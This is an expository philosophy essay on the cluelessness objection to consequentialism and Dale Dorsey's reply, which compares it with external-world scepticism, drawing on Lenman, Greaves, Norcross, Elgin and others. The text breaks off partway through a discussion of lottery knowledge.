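# Dale Dorsey's reply to the cluelessness argument against consequentialism

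## What is the cluelessness argument against consequentialism?

Consequentialist moral theories hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) argues that consequentialism fails because we cannot know most of what our acts bring about. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dale Dorsey (2012) replied that this objection should trouble consequentialists no more than external-world scepticism troubles metaphysical realists. Metaphysical realists hold that the world is as it is independently of what we believe or can know about it. External-world scepticism is the view that we do not know, or are not justified in believing, anything about the world outside our minds.

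Lenman's main target is objective consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would have better consequences over all time. "All time" is meant literally. Hájek writes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that the consequences in the standard statement run "perhaps until the end of history". Expected-value consequentialism instead ranks acts by the average value of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability on the agent's evidence. Suppose a lifeboat captain can either save one sailor nearby for certain or head for a distant wreck where, on her evidence, she has a one-in-five chance of saving ten. Heading for the wreck would save an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 lives, compared with 1 for staying nearby, so expected-value consequentialism ranks it higher. But if the wreck has already sunk with everyone aboard, saving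 the one sailor is the right act under objective consequentialism, even though the captain could not have known that.

Consequentialists also separate a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The criterion need not serve as the decision procedure. A surgeon who paused mid-operation to add up consequences, for example, would probably do more harm than one who followed her training. A consequentialist can therefore tell her to follow her training and still hold that her act is right because of its consequences.

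### Ripples on a pond

Consequentialists knew long before Lenman that acts have remote effects, and some had a reason for ignoring them. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever act one chose, until the act leaves only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". J. J. C. Smart wrote more confidently in 1973 that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". If they were right, nearly all the difference in value between two acts would lie in their foreseeable effects, those the agent has reason to think more likely on one option than on another. We could then judge acts by those effects and seldom go wrong.

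Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), uses a harmless act to explain why the picture fails. In her example, she helps an old lady across the road on her way home from work. For the rest of that day, both of them reach each point on the pavement at a slightly different time than they otherwise would have. They delay some passers-by for a few seconds and let others through sooner, and those people do the same to others. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child the couple has. The consequences of helping the old lady rather than walking past then include everything that child does and the absence of everything the other child would have done.

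Helping her was therefore an identity-affecting act, meaning one that changes which people will later exist. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Derek Shiller uses the working test that nobody could have had different parents or different DNA. On this test, some acts change identities directly, such as murdering a would-be parent or introducing two future spouses. Many more do so indirectly. In Shiller's example, a choice of breakfast cereal alters what a roommate eats, then the roommate's dinner plans, and finally when the roommate's friends have sex.

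A changed conception can have larger effects than the act that caused it, whereas ripples weaken as they spread. The new person's life is as eventful as anyone else's, and Greaves argues that most of what one child does and the other would not have done matters more than helping one old lady on one occasion. The number of changed conceptions also grows with time. If people have two children each on average, one altered birth leads to two in the next generation, then four, then eight. By descent alone, the number passes eight billion at the thirty-third doubling, after about a thousand years if a generation lasts thirty. Chance delays like those in the street speed the process up.

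Another gap in Moore's reasoning is his inference that, because later events depend on a great many acts, no single act can influence them much. As Shiller points out, an event can be the product of many acts and still be highly sensitive to each of them. A person's existence is such an event, since it required every one of thousands of earlier meetings to happen as it did. Shiller suggests that Moore, writing in "a time of genetic ignorance", may not have seen this.

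### The bandit and the pregnant woman

Lenman's best-known illustration, which Shiller quotes, is set around 100 BC in what is now southern Germany. A bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except Angie, a pregnant woman he finds hiding in a house that is about to burn. He spares her on "a whim of compassion". Lenman asks us to suppose that Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. In that case, Hitler's millions of victims "are thus also victims of Richard's sparing of Angie", and perhaps, by consequentialist standards, Richard should have killed her.

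The "perhaps" is needed because, even with historians' hindsight, nobody can say whether Richard did the right thing. On the day, it was clear that Angie and her child would both live if he spared her and both die if he didn't. But under objective consequentialism, the rightness of his act depends on the whole difference between the history that followed and the history that would have followed her death. That difference includes Hitler's crimes, but also everything, good and bad, that Angie's other descendants did over two thousand years, and everything that the people who would have lived in their place would have done. The effects are still accumulating, because her descendants will go on having children.

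The arithmetic of descent suggests that Lenman's case is not unusual. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and Shiller puts the number of lines of descent from Angie's generation to Hitler on the order of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about a one followed by thirty zeros. (With thirty-year generations, the figure falls to about 2<sup>66</sup>, which is still some seventy billion billion.) Only a few hundred million people were alive at the time, so the lines must run through the same people many times, and most people of that era who have any descendants in the twentieth century are ancestors of Hitler. Anyone who spared, fed or married off one of these people is in roughly the same position as Richard.

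The argument also needs a premise that Shiller makes explicit, which is that a different set of people would produce a history that differs in ways that matter. If replacement populations always behaved much as the originals would have, wars and governments could stay about the same even if everyone were replaced. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, lists this objection among the possible replies, as a doubt about whether the Holocaust required Hitler's birth.

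Shiller develops the doubt into a new defence of fading effects. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a deck and shuffle fairly, the card's starting position makes no difference to your chance of drawing it. If nature contains enough genuinely chancy events, the generations between Richard and the twentieth century may have acted as a similar shuffle. Richard's mercy would then have raised the chance of Hitler's own birth, since Hitler had to descend from Angie, but left the chance of somebody just like Hitler about the same. This is a better argument than Moore's, but Shiller grants that it is unclear whether any events are chancy in the required sense, and the argument does not work in a deterministic world. Lenman had set chance aside because he thought endlessly branching futures would make things harder for consequentialists, and he compared just two determinate futures. Greaves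 likewise assumes determinism, so that there is a fact about what each act would have led to. Hájek thinks that consequentialists assume such facts too readily, and finds in their standard definition "a startling metaphysical presupposition" about what would have happened otherwise.

Another way to block the argument is to count fewer things as consequences. In everyday talk, we often treat a causal chain as broken once somebody else makes a free choice. By that standard, the Holocaust was a consequence of what Hitler and his followers chose to do, not of Richard's mercy. The MIT notes raise this possibility along with a problem for it. A consequentialist's reason to give to famine relief does not depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine. Someone who cares about outcomes as such has little reason to exclude one merely because another person's decision is part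 of the causal chain leading to it.

### From ignorance to the rejection of consequentialism

If most important acts, and many trivial ones, alter the future on a vast scale and in ways that nobody can trace, then their foreseeable effects are, in the phrase used in the MIT notes, "a drop in the ocean". In an invented example, an act saves one life that its alternative would not, and the net effect of everything unforeseeable is equally likely to be anything from a million lives lost to a million saved. The probability that the act has the better total consequences is then 50.00005 per cent. Greaves similarly concludes that we can never justifiably be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act is objectively better than another.

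"Cluelessness" here means having no idea which of two acts is better once all their consequences are counted. This is a much stronger claim than the familiar complaint that consequences are hard to predict, and Dorsey distinguishes Lenman's argument from traditional epistemic objections to consequentialism. Philosophers disagree about how many actions the argument covers. The MIT notes apply it to "very many of our actions", whereas Joe Slater's restatement in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2026 implies that consequentialists cannot know the moral status of any of their actions. Slater finds a possible exception in what he calls closed scenarios, cases described so that large-scale causal spread is impossible. One example might be two passengers sharing the last painkillers on a ship that is about to fall into the sun. The exception is small, since almost nobody is ever in such a situation.

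Philosophers draw two different conclusions from this. One is that consequentialism cannot guide action. Richard Yetter Chappell reconstructs Lenman's argument for this conclusion in an essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. In his reconstruction, we have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be, so we have no idea what reasons for action consequentialism gives us. An adequate ethical theory must guide us, so consequentialism is inadequate.

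The natural defence is that consequentialism is only a criterion of rightness, and that we should choose what to do by some more manageable procedure. According to the MIT notes, Lenman replies that a consequentialist can justify a decision procedure only on the grounds that using it actually produces the best results. The results of adopting a procedure stretch into the far future just as those of a single act do, he argues, so if we are clueless about acts, we are also clueless about procedures.

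Elinor Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, gives a reason for thinking that a moral theory must be able to guide people. She argues that an account of right action must be such that we could reasonably hold people responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. She borrows the case of someone who can save a life only by beating Karpov at chess. The person is physically able to make a winning series of moves, but does not know which moves they are. Choosing the act with the best consequences over all time seems similar, because that act is open to us but we cannot identify it. Mason reports that many consequentialists accept a constraint of this kind and move to a view on which rightness depends on the agent's prospects rather than on what actually happens. Expected-value consequentialism is such a view, and Lenman argues separately against moving to it.

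The other conclusion is that consequentialism is false, because it makes unknowable something that we plainly know. The MIT notes set out this reasoning in nine steps, which reduce to six:

1. Very many acts, including most of the morally important ones, have massive effects that nobody can trace, and their foreseeable effects are tiny by comparison.
2. If consequentialism is true, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
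3. So if consequentialism is true, it is very nearly impossible to tell whether we act rightly in most cases that matter.
4. Hitler, in starting the Holocaust, changed on an enormous scale which people would later exist, so if consequentialism is true it is very nearly impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly.
5. It is not even nearly impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly.
6. Therefore consequentialism is not true.

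This argument does not depend on a demand for guidance, since Hitler's choices lie in the past. It depends mainly on step 5, and a defender of objective consequentialism can reply that we know less than that step assumes. We know that Hitler set out to murder millions of people and largely succeeded, and that he deserves the severest blame. But we do not know whether history as a whole will go worse because of him, and that is all "wrong" means on objective consequentialism. This reply is consistent but hard to accept, because most people who say that Hitler acted wrongly are not making a forecast about the next hundred thousand years, and they would not withdraw the remark if they learned that such a forecast was impossible.

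Lenman concludes that consequentialism fails, not only that it is hard to use. Mason, in an earlier article, *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), reports him as arguing that it "fails as a moral theory". The MIT notes interpret his main argument as the one from Hitler's wrongness, and list the lack of a usable decision procedure under "another worry". Tyler Cowen, in *Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), also takes the challenge to be about whether the theory is true. He says that if we cannot know 90 or even 99.9 per cent of what counts towards a good outcome, we may wonder whether we have the correct moral theory at all.

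Lenman believes that other moral theories escape this problem. In passages that Chappell quotes, he allows that the invisible consequences of an act "very plausibly matter too", but holds that non-consequentialists should ordinarily not regard them as a moral concern, any more than the damage done by a meteor. Chappell finds this incredible. Suppose that opening a box from the gods will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and you have no clue which. You would have no reason to open it or leave it shut, but you ought to care a great deal about what it will do and wish badly that you knew. Greaves goes further and denies that the problem is specific to consequentialism. She argues that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and that if we have no idea which act has the better consequences, nobody can give them that weight, whatever else matters on their theory.

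## Do the unknown effects cancel out, or drop out of expected value?

If Greaves is right that cluelessness would trouble every plausible moral theory, then non-consequentialists also have reason to show that we are not clueless. Philosophers have tried to show this in two ways. Some argue that the good and bad unforeseeable effects of an act roughly cancel out, so that foreseeable effects determine which of two acts is actually better. Others concede that the unforeseeable effects may be enormous, but argue that they add nothing to the difference in expected value between two acts.

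### The balancing-out hypothesis

Dorsey uses the term "balancing-out hypothesis" for the claim that the unforeseeable effects roughly cancel. Greaves calls it the cancellation postulate. By Greaves's account, Dorsey holds that it "seems plausible" a priori (before we look at any evidence), while granting that "there is no evidence in its favour". The hypothesis is appealing because an act that changes thousands of births will cause some murderers and some doctors to exist and prevent others from existing, and one might expect the good and bad effects to be about equal.

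Greaves's objection comes from the theory of random walks. Suppose a walker tosses a fair coin repeatedly, stepping forward on heads and back on tails. Her position after n tosses, S, is the sum of n steps, each +1 or −1. Multiplying out S² gives the squares of the n steps, each equal to 1, plus products of different steps, which average zero because the steps are independent. So S² averages n, and the walker's typical distance from her starting point is about √n, which is 10 steps after a hundred tosses and 1,000 steps after a million.

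The steps cancel only relative to the total distance walked. After a million tosses, a distance of 1,000 is only a tenth of one per cent of the ground she has covered, which may be why the hypothesis seems plausible. But an act's foreseeable effects have to be compared with the absolute size of the remainder, which keeps growing. Even without the mathematics, Greaves thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two possible children in her street example did almost exactly as much good as each other, and adding more children only makes this less likely.

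The random walk simplifies by treating effects as equal in size, additive and independent. Relaxing independence does not obviously help Dorsey, because one person's acts tend to be good or bad together, which makes the remainder larger. For the hypothesis to hold, good effects would have to cause bad ones of matching size, and we would need evidence of a mechanism for this. Greaves also lists Cowen as someone who relies on cancellation, at least for "big" actions. This seems to misread him, because Cowen writes that "we cannot count on all or even most perturbations to cancel out" and bases his argument on something else.

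How much is a foreseeable advantage worth if the rest doesn't cancel? Samuel Elgin, in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015), calculates it for a simple model. He compares two acts, A and B, where A's foreseeable effects are better by 10 utiles (units of value). Each act also has n unforeseen effects, each as likely to be good as bad. The probability that exactly k of an act's unforeseen effects are good is then

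P(k) = n! / (2ⁿ k! (n − k)!)

Elgin adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which B's total exceeds A's. With 1,000 unforeseen effects for each act, he finds a chance of more than 40 per cent that B has the better consequences.

His figure follows if each unforeseen effect is worth either plus or minus one utile. An act with k good effects out of n then has a net unforeseen value of k − (n − k) = 2k − n. To overcome A's lead of 10, B needs at least six more good effects than A. When n is 1,000, the two acts typically differ by about √(n/2), or 22 good effects, and the probability that B has at least six more than A is 40.3 per cent. The same calculation for other values of n gives the following results, where ties account for the remaining probability.

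| Unforeseen effects per act | Chance that A is better | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 73.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 58.0% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 46.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.3% | 49.7% |

Elgin concludes that going by foreseeable consequences is "barely more reliably good than acting completely at random". This is correct as a claim about how often A turns out better than B. But in every row of the table A is also better than B by 10 utiles on average, because the unforeseen effects of both acts average zero. Elgin's result therefore undermines the hope of picking the actually better act most of the time, but it gives no reason to stop ranking acts by expected value.

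### Norcross's prisoners

Alastair Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, had already described a case in which the unforeseeable effects are larger than the foreseeable ones and the choice is still easy. A dictator lets you decide whether a prisoner named Smith lives or dies. He also tosses a coin, whose result you will never learn, to determine how your choice affects another prisoner, Jones. If it lands heads, Jones shares Smith's fate, and if it lands tails, he gets the opposite. Choosing life for Smith saves 1.5 lives in expectation, and choosing death saves 0.5.

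Norcross then adds a third prisoner, Wilson, with a coin toss of his own. Choosing life for Smith now saves two lives in expectation, and choosing death saves one. Choosing life can now turn out worse, because if both coins land tails, it saves only Smith, while choosing death would have saved both Jones and Wilson. The chance of this is one in four, which is hardly a reason to let Smith die.

Norcross thinks the choice is just as clear with seven million other prisoners. Suppose each has a separate coin toss. The net effect of your decision on them will typically be about √7,000,000, or some 2,600 lives, saved or lost. Choosing life for Smith then has only a 50.015 per cent chance of being better, but its expected advantage is still exactly one life, and there is no reason to choose death.

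In this case, you are entitled to assign probabilities of one half because you know that the dictator tossed coins. In real life, you have no such knowledge about whether helping an old lady across the road would lead to a dictatorship or prevent one, so an expected-value consequentialist needs another justification for assigning equal probabilities.

### The principle of indifference

Greaves gets them from a symmetry. Let E₁ and E₂ be two later histories, one with an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century and one without. Perhaps helping the old lady would lead to E₁ and walking past to E₂. Perhaps it is the other way round. If each of these possibilities has probability p, and V stands for value, their joint contribution to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past is

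p × (V(E₁) − V(E₂)) + p × (V(E₂) − V(E₁)) = 0

The contribution is zero however terrible the dictator is. If the same holds for every unforeseeable effect, the foreseeable effects alone determine which act has the higher expected value. Greaves notes Fred Feldman's 2006 objection that we are even more clueless about expected value than about actual value, because we would have to estimate the expected value of each act. She replies that we need only the difference in expected value between the two acts, which we can know without knowing either total.

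The two probabilities have to be equal, or extremely close to it. If a million lives depend on which possibility is true, a difference of one in a million between the probabilities matters as much as saving one life for certain, so a vague sense that the two possibilities are "about equally likely" is not enough.

This is why the reply needs a principle of indifference, the rule that two possibilities get equal probability when the evidence favours neither. Greaves agrees with Lenman about this. Without it, she says, we could not criticise someone who arbitrarily gave one possibility a probability of 0.9 while admitting they had no reason to favour it.

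Lenman rejects the principle, and in its unrestricted form it is inconsistent, because the probabilities it gives depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that Greaves is about to take a book from her shelf and that each cover is a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the book is red, so the principle gives "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each. But you also have no evidence about which colour it is, so if there are ten possible colours, the principle gives red a probability of one tenth.

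Allowing only natural divisions may not help, because some cases seem to have none and others have too many. As Greaves points out, it is doubtful that there is a natural list of colours, since nothing settles whether turquoise counts separately from blue and green. Now suppose a 100-kilometre journey took between one and two hours. If we spread probability evenly over the possible times, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is one half. If we spread it evenly over the possible average speeds, from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour, the chance is two thirds. Time and speed are equally natural ways to describe a journey. Many philosophers of probability have concluded that no rule like indifference is true, and that we must learn about frequencies or mechanisms before we can say what probabilities are reasonable.

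Greaves thinks this rejects too much. The paradoxes refute the unrestricted principle, but a restricted one could still be true, since almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction for most cases of interest. But in some cases we plainly do reason this way, and should. If you know only that someone is about to toss a coin with a head and a tail, any probability for heads other than one half seems arbitrary. Her scientific example is the medical trial, where statisticians combine the results with a starting probability, often a "flat" one that spreads probability evenly. She argues that someone who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about which treatments are likely to help. This argument will mostly persuade people who share her Bayesian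 view of what trials are for, and doctors can sometimes take their starting probabilities from records of earlier patients instead.

Greaves's better argument is about the old lady. She uses the term simple cluelessness for cases in which every story about an act's remote effects has an equally plausible mirror image for the alternative. For any chain of events in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is a matching chain in which walking past her does. Greaves thinks it is intuitively clear that we should give both chains in each pair equal probability. This argument also seems to avoid the problem with the book. If you split one story into ten more detailed versions, you can split its mirror image into ten matching versions. Red and not-red do not match in this way, because "not red" covers many colours and "red" only one.

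Mason defends indifference differently in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*. She accepts that we cannot predict long-term consequences or defend the principle independently. But she argues that all practical rationality depends on it, so abandoning it would mean abandoning much more than consequentialism. For example, suppose someone is choosing between two jobs purely for her own benefit. Either job might lead to a fatal accident in thirty years' time, and unless she treats those possibilities as equally likely, she has no basis for preferring the better-paid one. Mason compares the principle to induction as P. F. Strawson understood it. He thought it a mistake to ask for a further justification of induction, because reasoning inductively is part of being rational.

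Mason's argument makes it hard for Lenman to use the failure of the principle of indifference against consequentialists alone, but it may not give anyone a reason to believe the probabilities are equal. A sceptic could agree that we cannot do without the principle and still deny that this justifies it.

Chappell thinks you can keep your estimate of one life saved without a principle of indifference. If someone warns that the child you save may be an ancestor of a future Hitler, he thinks you can answer that this is no reason at all unless saving the child raises the risk of a future Hitler. He puts the burden of proof on the objector. This is a sensible reply to a critic, but it probably still relies on indifference. Expected value is a sum over all possible outcomes, so leaving out the remote ones produces the same ranking as treating them as evenly balanced.

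### Does one life still matter beside such large stakes?

Lenman has another objection, which would apply even if the probabilities were equal. He asks us to imagine planning the D-Day landings and choosing between two beaches. One is probably much better than the other, and the future of civilisation may depend on the choice, but we have no idea which one is better. We do know that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this is at best an extremely weak reason to choose beach B. He suggests that if consequentialism is true, every foreseeable benefit, including saving a human life, gives us a similarly weak reason to act.

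Chappell replies to Lenman that the strength of a consequentialist reason depends on how much value is at stake in absolute terms, "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean", so saving a life matters as much when millions of other lives depend on unknown factors as when none do. The same reply appears in the MIT notes. Norcross argues for it using an example from Bernard Williams, who faulted a theory for assessing the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. Norcross replies that if there were no moral difference, an Allied soldier arriving at Auschwitz would have no moral reason to prevent one last murder.

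Lenman also thinks it is sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance like one that comes from knowing that nothing important will happen. Chappell agrees that the two situations differ, but he thinks the difference affects how we should feel, not what we should choose, as in his example of the box from the gods.

Cowen changes Lenman's example. Suppose that landing at beach A will kill a hundred innocent civilians, whose deaths have no bearing on the war. We should obviously choose beach B, although we know no more than before about which beach is better for defeating Hitler. This suggests that the dog's broken leg seemed not to matter because it is a small harm, and that our uncertainty explains less of that impression than Lenman supposed.

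Cowen suspects that the original example draws on what he calls the Principle of Roughness. A critic who judges Beethoven and Mozart roughly equal need not rank Beethoven higher because someone finds a new two-minute piano piece by him, though fifty new symphonies as good as the Fifth would change the ranking. Cowen does not argue for the principle, but he thinks that many people accept it and that it favours what he calls "big event consequentialism", on which we should attend especially to very large benefits and harms. His main example is stopping a terrorist with a nuclear bomb in Manhattan. He adds that if we can estimate nothing about the long run, we should give decisive weight to the possibility that there is no long run, perhaps because an asteroid will strike, and in that case stopping the bomber is clearly best.

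The asteroid argument works only if the long-run possibilities contribute nothing to the comparison, which the principle of indifference was supposed to establish. If those possibilities are merely rough in Cowen's sense, a small chance of a short future may be no more decisive than the two-minute piano piece. Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), worries instead that larger acts may have comparably larger hidden consequences. They may not, because even a trivial act may eventually change the identity of everyone alive, and a nuclear explosion could only do so sooner. But this also means that Cowen's big events have to be weighed against a whole future history, beside which even the loss of Manhattan could look small.

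### Patterns of action

Burch-Brown's own proposal is to evaluate patterns of action rather than single acts. She argues from statistical theory that certain patterns tend to have better consequences, even if we cannot tell how any single act will turn out, and that we can recommend strategies on that basis.

Elgin's model shows how this could work. With 1,000 unforeseen effects per act, a single choice of A over B gains 10 utiles on average, against a typical random swing of about 45. Over 100 independent choices of this kind, the average gain adds up to 1,000 utiles, while the typical swing grows only with the square root of the number of choices, to about 450. Square-root growth defeated the balancing-out hypothesis, but here it helps the consequentialist, because someone who always picks A has a nearly 99 per cent chance of ending up ahead of someone who always picks B.

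Far more acts are needed for the gains to match the hidden effects when those effects are large. In the earlier example, an act saves one life, but its unforeseeable effects may cause or prevent up to a million deaths. People would have to perform about 330 billion such acts before the accumulated gain matched the typical swing in their combined hidden effects. Even that figure is correct only if the acts are independent of one another, but they all alter the same future.

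Burch-Brown says that the law of large numbers applies only to events that we can usefully treat as having an underlying probability distribution. Dice throws meet this condition because the many small influences on each throw cancel out over many throws. She acknowledges that it is difficult to say exactly when this will happen. We have observed many dice throws but only one human history, so it is hard to be confident that the long-run effects of our acts also meet the condition.

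### Are the simple cases really simple?

Elaine Lok-Lam Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) challenges Greaves most directly. Greaves contrasts simple cluelessness with complex cluelessness, in which we have specific reasons on both sides about long-run effects and no clear way to weigh them. Yim argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes.

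The old lady example shows why one might think so. Onlookers who see someone help her may become slightly more considerate. She may also come to rely on strangers and take more risks in traffic. We have no exactly matching reason to expect either effect from walking past her. Such influences on people's habits are tiny, but they could matter a great deal over many generations, and a one-in-a-million imbalance is enough to outweigh a life when a million lives are at stake. Cowen used slight imbalances like these to defend consequentialism. In another version of his D-Day example, we know only that beach A would be better in the unlikely event of a windstorm, and he rightly says that we should land there. But if one slight clue about the main consequences can decide a choice, several that point in different directions can leave us unsure what to choose.

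Greaves describes cases of complex cluelessness as "ubiquitous", but her defence of indifference still holds if we apply it to individual effects rather than whole acts. A few seconds' delay may change which child a stranger conceives, but as far as anyone can tell, that change is as likely to do good as harm, so we can leave it out. Most acts probably have effects of this kind along with others that have no matching opposite possibility. Indifference removes the chance effects from the calculation, which helps because Lenman's examples relied on them, but it cannot guarantee that an act's other long-run effects also add up to zero.

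### What objective consequentialists are left with

If the expected-value reply succeeds completely, expected-value consequentialists can say that Hitler acted wrongly, because the foreseeable effects of starting the Holocaust were catastrophic and the unforeseeable ones did not count for or against it. Objective consequentialists cannot use this argument, because they need to know the actual consequences, and neither Norcross nor Greaves claims that we can know much about those.

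An objective consequentialist may still adopt expected value as her decision procedure. When Lenman asks what justifies the procedure, she can answer, with Chappell, that it was never meant to make the best outcome likely. Suppose a doctor has three drugs. One will certainly bring partial relief. Of the other two, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor does not know which is which. The first drug is the sensible choice, even though the doctor can be sure it is not the best one. But according to objective consequentialism, prescribing it is wrong, and the doctor knows it is wrong. In most other cases, the consequentialist will not know whether her act is right, however carefully she calculates. To keep her criterion of rightness, she has to argue that a moral theory can be true even though we can hardly ever know which acts it makes right.

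## What does Dorsey's comparison with scepticism show?

Dorsey defends consequentialism, whose verdicts we can hardly ever know, by comparing it with a view about the physical world that most of us already accept.

### How cluelessness differs from older objections

The older epistemic objections start from the limits of particular agents. A surgeon has no time to add up consequences, a government lacks the data, and most of us cannot find the moves that would beat Karpov at chess. More time or better data would reduce many of these limits. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* cites several earlier discussions of these objections, including Frances Howard-Snyder's *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997).

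Lenman's argument, by contrast, concerns consequences that Dorsey calls "wholly unknowable". Better forecasting would not help much, and neither would hindsight, as the case of Richard and Angie showed.

This makes Lenman's argument look more like external-world scepticism than an ordinary complaint about missing information. A better telescope may help an astronomer who does not know how far away a star is, but it does not answer the sceptic, who asks why anything we see through a telescope should count as evidence about a world outside our minds. That is probably why Dorsey separates Lenman's argument from the older ones before he makes his comparison.

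### The parity argument

A sceptic typically describes a situation in which everything would seem just as it does now but nearly all our beliefs would be false. You might be a brain in a vat, for example, with a computer feeding you the experience of reading this page. Since you could not tell the difference, the sceptic concludes that you do not know you are reading anything. Metaphysical realism is open to this challenge because it allows things to differ, even permanently, from how they seem. In the eighteenth century, George Berkeley denied that physical objects could differ from appearances in this way, arguing that they are nothing but ideas in minds. Few philosophers have thought scepticism a good enough reason to agree with him.

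Dorsey's abstract states the comparison and its upshot, but not the steps between them. One reconstruction has six steps:

1. If metaphysical realism is true, the facts about the world do not depend on what we can know about them.
2. The sceptic argues that we therefore cannot know these facts.
3. Even people who cannot answer the sceptic have no good reason, on that ground, to reject realism.
4. If objective consequentialism is true, the facts about which acts are right do not depend on what we can know about them, and Lenman argues that we cannot know them.
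5. There is no relevant difference between the two cases.
6. So even people who cannot answer Lenman have no good reason, on that ground, to reject objective consequentialism.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a companions-in-guilt argument. As Fletcher explains in *Uneasy Companions*, people who argue this way point out that one domain has features very much like those that cause unease in another. If we would not abandon the first domain because of those features, we should not abandon the second. Moral realists often use this strategy against moral sceptics, while Dorsey uses it to defend a particular moral theory, consequentialism.

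The "awkward philosophical position" belongs to a critic who argues that consequentialism must be false because, if it were true, we could not know which acts are right. She has to explain why she does not reason the same way about realism. She could try to refute the sceptic, but then her case against consequentialism would depend on one of the oldest unsolved problems in epistemology. She could give up realism, but that is a lot to give up for an argument about ethics. Otherwise she has to reject step 5 by finding a relevant difference between consequentialism and realism.

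There are three obvious candidates. Each is followed below by the best reply available to someone who accepts the comparison. These replies are not in Dorsey's abstract.

### Bare possibilities and good evidence

The sceptic has no evidence that anyone is a brain in a vat, and her argument requires only that it be possible. Lenman, by contrast, relies on facts about conception and descent for which we have excellent evidence, so we cannot dismiss them as far-fetched the way we can dismiss the sceptic's scenario.

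This difference affects how sure we should be that we are ignorant. (Chappell, in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, regards cluelessness as itself an extreme sceptical claim.) It does not obviously affect what follows from the ignorance. Nobody will ever know exactly how many herring were in the North Sea at noon on 1 January 1500, but our very good reasons for thinking so do not lead us to conclude that there was no such number. If evidence of our ignorance does not count against a fact about herring, it should not count against a fact about consequences either.

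Dorsey needs the comparison with scepticism because lost facts of this kind are isolated gaps in what we know. Lenman argues that we are ignorant of the moral status of nearly everything we do, and we can't tell from the herring example whether a theory can survive ignorance on that scale. Lost facts may still seem a better comparison in one respect, since they don't require anyone to imagine a brain in a vat.

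### Hands and Hitler

G. E. Moore answered the sceptic in 1939 by holding up his hands. He argued that he knew he had hands, that hands are external objects, and that external objects therefore exist. On this approach, any argument that implies we do not know such things must contain a mistake, even if we cannot find it. A realist about the external world can then keep her realism and still claim to know that she has hands. She might reject the sceptic's assumption that she must rule out being a brain in a vat before she can know this.

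Critics of consequentialism can also start, as Moore did, from something we know. In the version of Lenman's argument in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, they start from our knowledge that Hitler acted wrongly. An objective consequentialist who copied Moore would agree that we know this, keep her theory, and look for a mistake in Lenman's assumptions. But those assumptions are mostly about how children are conceived and how many descendants people have, and they are well supported. If we insist that we know Hitler acted wrongly, rejecting the theory is easier than rejecting the assumptions. Lenman's evidence therefore matters after all, because it prevents the consequentialist from using the reply that Moore gave the realist.

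A test from Perl, in *Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions?*, sharpens the contrast. Suppose Anne knows that a glass contains water. If a reliable person tells her that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, she can normally come to know that the glass contains H<sub>2</sub>O. Moore's reasoning has the same form: if you know that you have hands and learn that hands are external objects, you can conclude that there are external objects. The inference isn't odd, though philosophers dispute whether it should move a sceptic.

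Suppose someone knows that Hitler acted wrongly and then learns from a reliable source that objective consequentialism is true. She should be able to conclude that history as a whole will go worse because of him. Hardly anyone would draw that conclusion, and we would be more likely to say that she no longer knows whether he acted wrongly.

The best reply for a defender of the parity is to concede the point. In one of the two responses that Slater discusses, consequentialists accept widespread ignorance but deny that it detracts from the truth of their theory. Someone can admit to Lenman that she does not know whether Hitler acted wrongly and still be a consequentialist, just as someone can admit to the sceptic that she does not know she has hands and still be a realist. But this makes the comparison less attractive than it first appeared, because most realists have never admitted that they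 do not know they have hands. Slater doubts that many people will find the response satisfying.

### Moral beliefs as lottery tickets

An objective consequentialist might try to avoid this concession by saying that when an act's foreseeable effects are terrible enough, its total effects are very likely bad too. This claim is hard to believe because the balancing-out hypothesis fails. Silva argues in *Debunking Objective Consequentialism* that even if the claim were true, it would not give us knowledge.

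Dorsey starts from a familiar puzzle about lotteries. You hold a ticket in a fair lottery with very long odds. The draw has taken place, but you have not heard the result. Your ticket has almost certainly lost, yet most philosophers think you do not know that it has. A common explanation is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that you could not easily have been wrong. On this view, your belief that the ticket lost is not safe, because a slightly different arrangement of the balls would have made it the winner.

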